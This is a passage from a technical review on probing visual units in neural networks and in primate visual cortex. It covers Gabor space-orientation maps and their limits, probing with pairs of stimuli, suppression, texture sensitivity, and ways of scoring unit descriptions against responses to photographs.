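| Lima and colleagues | Fitted to mouse V1 | Gratings across the whole image | Not varied |
| Bian and colleagues | Fitted to macaque V4 | Shapes, textures, solids | Centred on the receptive field |

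Other studies measure location and orientation separately. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes radial tuning curves made by placing a curve in every patch and keeping the largest response, with a separate test for features that depend on position. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* probes a model of about 30,000 mouse neurons with moving oriented noise for orientation and flashing dots for location. Separate measurements can't show whether a unit prefers vertical stripes on the left and horizontal ones on the right.

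There seems to be no published space-orientation map for a trained convolutional classifier, a vision transformer or a network fitted to neurons. The InceptionV1 units described in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* would be good candidates for one. They respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and to coarse or smooth structure on the other. Averaging over locations would hide this difference and make such a unit look broadly tuned to frequency. A map might show small circles on one side and large ones on the other, if each half of the pattern has a measurable effect on its own.

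*Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* comes closest to producing a space-orientation map. It fitted networks to 166 neurons in macaque V1 and searched for the Gabor stimulus that each model neuron preferred. The search covered every position in a 40 by 40 pixel image, with 12 orientations, 8 phases, 8 sizes and 10 frequencies, or about 12.3 million stimuli. The researchers then overlaid a second Gabor at right angles to the preferred one. In the networks with divisive normalization, a form of gain control, the second Gabor lowered the response by at least 10% in about half of the neurons. The responses from the search include all the data needed to make a space-orientation map for each model neuron.

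## How far a Gabor map shows what a unit detects

Units with identical Gabor maps can behave very differently on a whole contour, so a map alone can't show that a unit detects contours. Calling a unit a contour detector because of its map assumes that its response to the whole contour follows from its responses to the pieces, and this assumption can be completely wrong.

### Three units with the same map

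Take two neighbouring places, A and B, on a vertical contour. Let $a$ be the output of a local detector for vertical stripes at A, and $b$ the output of a similar detector at B. Each output is 1 when a matching Gabor stimulus is present and 0 when it is absent. Three invented units combine them in different ways:

| Stimulus | $a$ | $b$ | $a+b$ | $a+b+ab$ | $a+b-ab$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor at A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
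| Gabor at B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contour through A and B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

With one Gabor at a time, either $a$ or $b$ is zero, so the product $ab$ is also zero and the units can't be told apart. One unit responds three times as strongly to the contour as to a piece, while another responds no more strongly to the contour. The map would be blank for a unit that outputs only $ab$, even though that unit would be the strictest contour detector of this kind.

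The problem remains even when neighbouring probes overlap, as they usually do. If a Gabor at A gives $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, and a Gabor at B gives the reverse, a unit that computes $a+b+ab$ outputs 1.4 for either Gabor alone. A unit that only adds its inputs, with weights of 1.17, also outputs 1.4 in both cases. With both Gabors present, the adding unit outputs 2.8 and the unit with the product outputs 3.84.

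Ceylan and Gutmann's network has no explicit products of this kind, but its gain control and logarithm still make separate Gabors interact. Suppose a second-layer unit pools two filters with weights of 1, and a Gabor that matches either filter makes that filter output 10. The unit's response to one such Gabor is $\log 101\approx4.62$. If both Gabors appear together without overlapping, gain control keeps the size of the input constant, so each filter's output falls to about 7.1. The squares still add up to 100, so the response is still 4.62 and the unit behaves like $a+b-ab$.

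### Probing with pairs

Showing two Gabors together would separate the three units. Let $r_{VH}$ be the response to vertical stripes at A and horizontal stripes at B, and name the other combinations in the same way. Then compute

$$\Delta=r_{VV}-r_{VH}-r_{HV}+r_{HH}.$$

If horizontal stripes leave both detectors at zero, $\Delta$ is 0 for $a+b$, 1 for $a+b+ab$ and −1 for $a+b-ab$. This comparison doesn't need a blank stimulus, which the 2018 network can't process. All four stimuli contain two patches, so the gain control at the input rescales them by about the same amount. The logarithm and the later gain control can still move $\Delta$ away from zero in any unit. Also measuring $\Delta$ in a third layer with random weights would show how much of it comes from those fixed steps.

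The grid of 12,288 Gabors suggested earlier for the 32 by 32 patch gives about 75 million pairs. Running them all takes about 87 trillion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do, and produces 4.5 billion responses for the 60 third-layer units. At two stimuli per second, the same experiment on an animal would take more than 14 months. Overlapping pairs would also need a version with light and dark swapped in one Gabor, which would at most double these figures.

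The search needs far fewer passes if one Gabor stays fixed at the place, orientation and frequency where the unit responds most, and only the other varies. This takes about 12,300 passes per unit, or 737,000 for the whole third layer, which is fewer than a dense grid of single Gabors requires. The search would miss interactions that don't involve the fixed Gabor. Even testing every pair would miss a unit that responds to a product of three inputs, and the grid contains about 309 billion triples.

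Physiologists study suppression by showing a test grating with and without a second grating, called a mask, laid across it. *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding* cites measurements from cat V1 in which the response to both gratings together, divided by the response to the test grating alone, averaged 0.11 at low test contrast and 0.71 at high test contrast. The mask may produce no response by itself, so a map made from single gratings can be blank at an orientation that strongly suppresses the neuron.

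### Different probes, different maps

A map can also depend on the shape of the probes. Victor, Mechler and colleagues tested this in *Responses of V1 Neurons to Two-Dimensional Hermite Functions* (2005), using two families of 36 small patterns. Each pattern is a polynomial multiplied by a Gaussian envelope. One family looks like faded gratings and checkerboards, and the other looks like faded rings and dartboards. The families have the same contrast energy, spatial extent and range of spatial frequencies.

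Patterns from either family can also be combined to build any pattern in the other. So if a neuron takes a weighted sum of the image and then applies a threshold, both families must give the same receptive field. Victor and colleagues showed every pattern and its negative to three cats and two macaques while recording from neurons in V1, and reconstructed a receptive field from each family separately.

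Of the 51 neurons that responded, 28 had receptive fields whose shapes differed significantly between the families. At the 5% level used, chance would produce two or three. The overall size of the response differed in 21 neurons, 12 of which also showed the difference in shape. Fourteen neurons showed neither difference. The effect appeared in both species and in both simple and complex cells.

Some of the individual differences were large. The two receptive fields of one complex cell were tilted 37° apart, although either alone would have looked like an ordinary oriented filter. Two neurons recorded at the same site responded well to the gratings and checkerboards but hardly at all to the rings and dartboards.

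Preferred orientation was more stable than preferred spatial frequency. Of the 20 neurons with a clear preferred orientation in both reconstructions, eight showed a significant difference between the two, and the average difference was 28°. For the 33 neurons with a clear preferred frequency in both, the two values differed by a factor of 2.1 on average and were not significantly correlated. Victor and colleagues caution that these summary values do not fully describe the receptive fields. Still, if the units of a network behave similarly, the direction of the lobes in a polar plot is more reliable than the size of the circle that gives the largest response.

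The same shape comparison wouldn't work on the 2018 network, because it relies on the difference between a unit's responses to a pattern and to its negative, which is zero for every unit above the first layer. A simpler check is to redraw the maps with short bars or edges instead of Gabors and compare the preferred orientation at each location. A contour that appears with only one kind of probe would be poor evidence of what the unit detects.

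### Suppression and texture

Evidence from V2 suggests that combinations of features matter beyond V1. Rowekamp and Sharpee fitted models to the responses of about 80 V2 neurons to natural images. On average, a neuron had 7.6 features that raised its response and 5.8 that lowered it, and suppressive edges tended to lie at right angles to nearby excitatory ones. The suppressive features made the models' responses to natural images more than eight times as sparse. Giving those features random orientations reduced the sparseness, so the right-angle arrangement contributes to the effect.

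Including products of pairs of pixels made the models predict new responses 3.9 times as well. This is weaker evidence for interactions between separate edges than it seems, because even the energy model of a single complex cell squares a weighted sum of pixels, which produces products of pixels.

A single Gabor can reveal suppression in a neuron only if the neuron fires steadily without a stimulus, because the firing rate can't fall below zero. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) found many such neurons in macaque V1 and V4. One kind of image raised their firing above the baseline, and another, equally consistent kind lowered it. The third-layer units of the 2018 network have signed outputs, so single Gabors can reveal suppression in them too, if the plots show negative responses.

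A map can also suggest the opposite of what a unit does with a full image. *A Two-Stage Cascade Model of BOLD Responses in Human Visual Cortex* includes a step that measures how much contrast energy varies from place to place, and this step has a stronger effect in V2 and V3 than in V1. If a unit output only this variance over four places, one Gabor would give energies of 1, 0, 0, 0 and a variance of 0.19, while four Gabors would give 1, 1, 1, 1 and a variance of zero. The map would show a response at every place, but the unit would not respond to a texture that filled all four.

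Experiments with natural textures test sensitivity to combinations more directly. In *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys*, Ziemba, Goris and colleagues (2024) measured the outputs of V1-like filters for photographs of textures and the correlations among those outputs, then adjusted white noise until it had the same correlations. For comparison, they made noise that matched only the photograph's spectrum, the amount of stripe energy at each orientation and frequency. In two awake macaques, V2 neurons were considerably more sensitive than V1 neurons to the difference between the two kinds of image.

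If we read a Gabor map as a list of weights on local stripe energy, it predicts the same average response to the texture and the matched noise, so it can't explain a preference between them. That preference is modest in single neurons, however. Ziemba and colleagues found that individual neurons carried much less information about the naturalness of a texture than the monkeys' choices did.

Deeper units in artificial networks also prefer naturalistic images to matched noise. In *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2017) showed 1,000 naturalistic images and 1,000 matched noise images to the convolutional networks AlexNet and VggNet, and to SHMAX, a layered sparse coding model trained without labels. The average preference was close to zero in the first layer of each and clearly positive in the higher layers,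 where some units responded only to the naturalistic images. Networks with random weights did not have this preference, so it comes from training.

The 2018 network probably has a strong preference for natural structure over matched noise, because its training noise had nearly the same frequency content as the photographs. If its third-layer units have this preference, their maps don't show it.

### Photographs, optimised images and fitted models

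The alternatives to Gabor probes can reveal some of these combinations, but each has weaknesses. The simplest is to collect the photographs that activate a unit most, like the patches printed beside the 2018 maps. These photographs contain whole contours and textures, but the collection may lack the unit's preferred pattern, as with those patches. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) describes further problems. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph doesn't show whether the bird or the branch caused the response. The usual display of nine images may also cover only one of several patterns that activate the unit.

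Optimisation creates an image for the unit, usually by starting from noise and changing the pixels step by step to raise the unit's output. This can find combinations that neither a Gabor grid nor a photograph collection contains, but some results look nothing like a natural image. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calls these "fooling" inputs. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), an optimised image activated a modelled face area about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face. The paper cautions that the model isn't treating the image as a face in any everyday sense.

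*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) reports that, in the last layer of InceptionV1, optimised images activate a unit through very different paths in the network than natural images do. The paper also argues that no such picture can guarantee a correct interpretation, because for every unit that a viewer interprets correctly, the same family of functions contains another that the viewer gets wrong. Gabor maps have this limitation too, as the units $a+b$ and $a+b+ab$ illustrate.

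Fitting a model to a unit's responses can capture products and suppression directly, if the modeller allows for them. With neurons, the main limit is accuracy. Karantzas and colleagues kept only neurons whose average recorded response had a correlation above 0.4 with the model's predictions. In V1, 98% of neurons passed, but in V4 only 52% did. With an artificial unit, the network itself gives the exact response to any image, so the reason to fit a model is to get a description simple enough to understand.

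All of these descriptions are harder to interpret when a unit responds to unrelated things. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows one unit that responds to people and brackets, and another that responds to donuts and carrots. Such units seem to become more common with depth. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) scored the channels in two layers of an image network for how many different things they responded to. The median score in the deeper layer was above the 75th percentile in the shallower one.

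If a unit responds to two unrelated patterns, its Gabor map shows them on top of each other. A unit that responds to either a vertical contour on the left or a horizontal one along the bottom can therefore have the same L-shaped map as a unit that responds strongly only when both are present. Telling the two units apart would require stimuli that contain pieces of both contours.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that, partly because of such units, researchers increasingly study features spread over many units. Some of these features are directions in a layer's activity, meaning that each one's value is a weighted sum of the units' outputs. Researchers can map such a direction without new probes by adding the units' recorded Gabor responses with the same weights.

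### How well a description predicts responses

A practical measure of any description of a unit is how well it lets someone predict the unit's response to a new image. Zimmermann and Borowski (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, asked people which of two square patches would change a unit's response more when placed over part of an image. People chose correctly 68% of the time with optimised images as a guide and 60% of the time with no guide. Simpler displays helped about as much as the optimised images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) found that photographs were a better guide than optimised images in a different task, in which people chose the image that activated a unit more.

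*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used a similar choice task to compare nine models. People saw one photograph that activated a unit strongly and one that activated it weakly, and used 18 reference images to decide which was which. Scores from this kind of task can overstate how good the descriptions are, because the two photographs come from opposite extremes of the unit's activation.

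This effect can be large. Suppose a description's predictions correlate at 0.48 with the actual responses, and both follow a bell curve. Given two random images, the description identifies the one with the stronger response 66% of the time. The same description is right 94% of the time when one image's response is two standard deviations above average and the other's is two below.

A correlation of 0.48 is realistic. For each V4 neuron, Karantzas and colleagues took the images that activated it most and least, then used a model fitted to human similarity judgments to measure how similar about 200,000 other images were to each of them. In neurons with graded responses, the two similarities explained on average 23% of the variance in their responses, a correlation of about 0.48. In neurons that responded strongly to only a few images, the similarities explained 13%. With random images in place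 of the most and least activating ones, the figures fell to 4% and 2%.

The two extreme images therefore explain part of a neuron's behaviour, but not most of it. Noise in the recordings can't account for the rest, because the responses came from the fitted models. Some of the unexplained behaviour may come from the similarity measure, which was not designed to match any neuron's tuning.

Several recent studies score verbal descriptions on ordinary images as well as extreme ones. *DUNE* (2026) uses one set of images to choose one concept, such as an object or a material, for each unit. A separate model then estimates how strongly the concept is present in each image of a new set, and the score is the correlation between these estimates and the unit's responses. *LINE* (2026) follows nearly the same procedure. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) uses 10,000 unseen images and thousands of units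 from two networks. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) puts such scores in a general framework that treats an explanation as a prediction of the unit's activity. A Gabor map can be scored in the same way.

### The case for artificial probes

*In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) argues that experimenters should use artificial stimuli to build models of neurons and natural images to test them. Features in photographs occur together, so a response to a photograph doesn't show which feature caused it. With a Gabor, an experimenter can change one parameter at a time.

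Rust and Movshon support this with the history of research on V1. By 2005, physiologists had extended the basic models of simple and complex cells in five ways, including gain control and suppression from outside the receptive field. They write that all five additions came from experiments with artificial stimuli, often in combination, and that nobody had shown a V1 response to natural images that the extended model couldn't explain. But they acknowledge that nobody could yet fit the complete model to a single neuron, which makes the lack of counterexamples less reassuring.

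They make an exception for neurons with complex properties and unknown wiring, for which natural images may be the best or only way to begin. The suppression that Rowekamp and Sharpee found in V2 is a good example. Deeper units of an artificial network are an intermediate case, because we know their wiring exactly but not what they respond to. Gabors suit the 2018 network better than AlexNet's last layers, because the 2018 network's first-layer filters resemble Gabors, while AlexNet's last layers respond weakly to simple shapes.

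Using a fixed set of probes also makes units comparable, because differences between two maps then reflect differences between the units, not the stimuli. Optimised images don't allow this comparison because each unit has its own. Physiologists can show the same Gabors to an animal, and a weak response to a Gabor is as informative as a strong one.

Gabor probes don't require a gradient, which an optimiser uses to adjust each pixel. They can therefore be used on neurons, where no gradient is available, and on networks that a researcher can run but not inspect. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) also works without gradients, searching for images that produce similar responses in a unit. In a standard ResNet50, another image classifier, the search converged in 67% of runs for one layer and 27% for a deeper one. A Gabor grid always finishes, but it tests only the patterns it includes.

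The main risk of artificial stimuli is that a model based only on simple stimuli may not generalise to natural environments, as the announcement of the Vision Sciences Society's *Model-optimized stimuli* symposium points out. We can measure whether a particular Gabor map generalises.

### Predicting photographs from the map

The test suggested earlier, predicting a unit's responses to new photographs from its map, is fair if the patches are a random sample of photographs that the network did not see in training. Let $e_i(I)$ be the stripe energy of patch $I$ at point $i$ of the probing grid, measured after rescaling the patch to a fixed contrast as the network does. The prediction is

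$$\hat r(I)=c+\sum_i w_i\,e_i(I).$$

The sum has 3,072 terms on the grid used above, with the four phases combined. The weights $w_i$ must come from the map alone. The constant $c$ doesn't affect the correlation between predictions and responses.

Using the plotted responses directly as weights would count some of them twice, because the probes overlap. Suppose a unit depends only on the energy at point 1, but a probe at point 2 also produces half as much energy at point 1 as a probe centred there. The map then shows responses of 1 and 0.5, even though the correct weights are 1 and 0. Since we know how much the probes overlap, we can solve for the weights that reproduce the map:

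$$w_1+0.5\,w_2=1,\qquad 0.5\,w_1+w_2=0.5,$$

which gives $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0$. On a full grid, the solution would need some smoothing, because heavily overlapping probes make small errors grow.

The correlation is easier to interpret next to those of other predictors:

| Predictor | Source of the weights |
|---|---|
| Another unit's map | Gabor responses of a different unit |
| The unit's own map | Its Gabor responses |
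| Best sum of stripe energies | Fitted to its responses to a separate set of photographs |
| Best sum with products of pairs | Fitted to the same photographs |

If the unit's own map does no better than another unit's map, the map contains little specific information about the unit. If the best sum does much better than the map, the weights measured with Gabors are misleading, as they could be for the V1 neurons whose receptive fields changed with the probes. If adding products helps a lot, the unit depends on combinations that no map of single Gabors can show. There are 4.7 million possible products, so the modeller would include only those for neighbouring locations.

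A high correlation could still leave the contour claim untested, because patches with a long contour may be rare in a random sample. A more direct test compares pairs of patches for which the map predicts the same response. In one patch, the stripe energy should come from a single continuous contour, and in the other, from separate edges or from noise with the same spectrum. If the unit responds more strongly to the continuous contour across many pairs, it detects something beyond the local stripes in its map. If it responds equally to both patches, it adds up local orientations and will respond to any image that contains enough of them in the right places.
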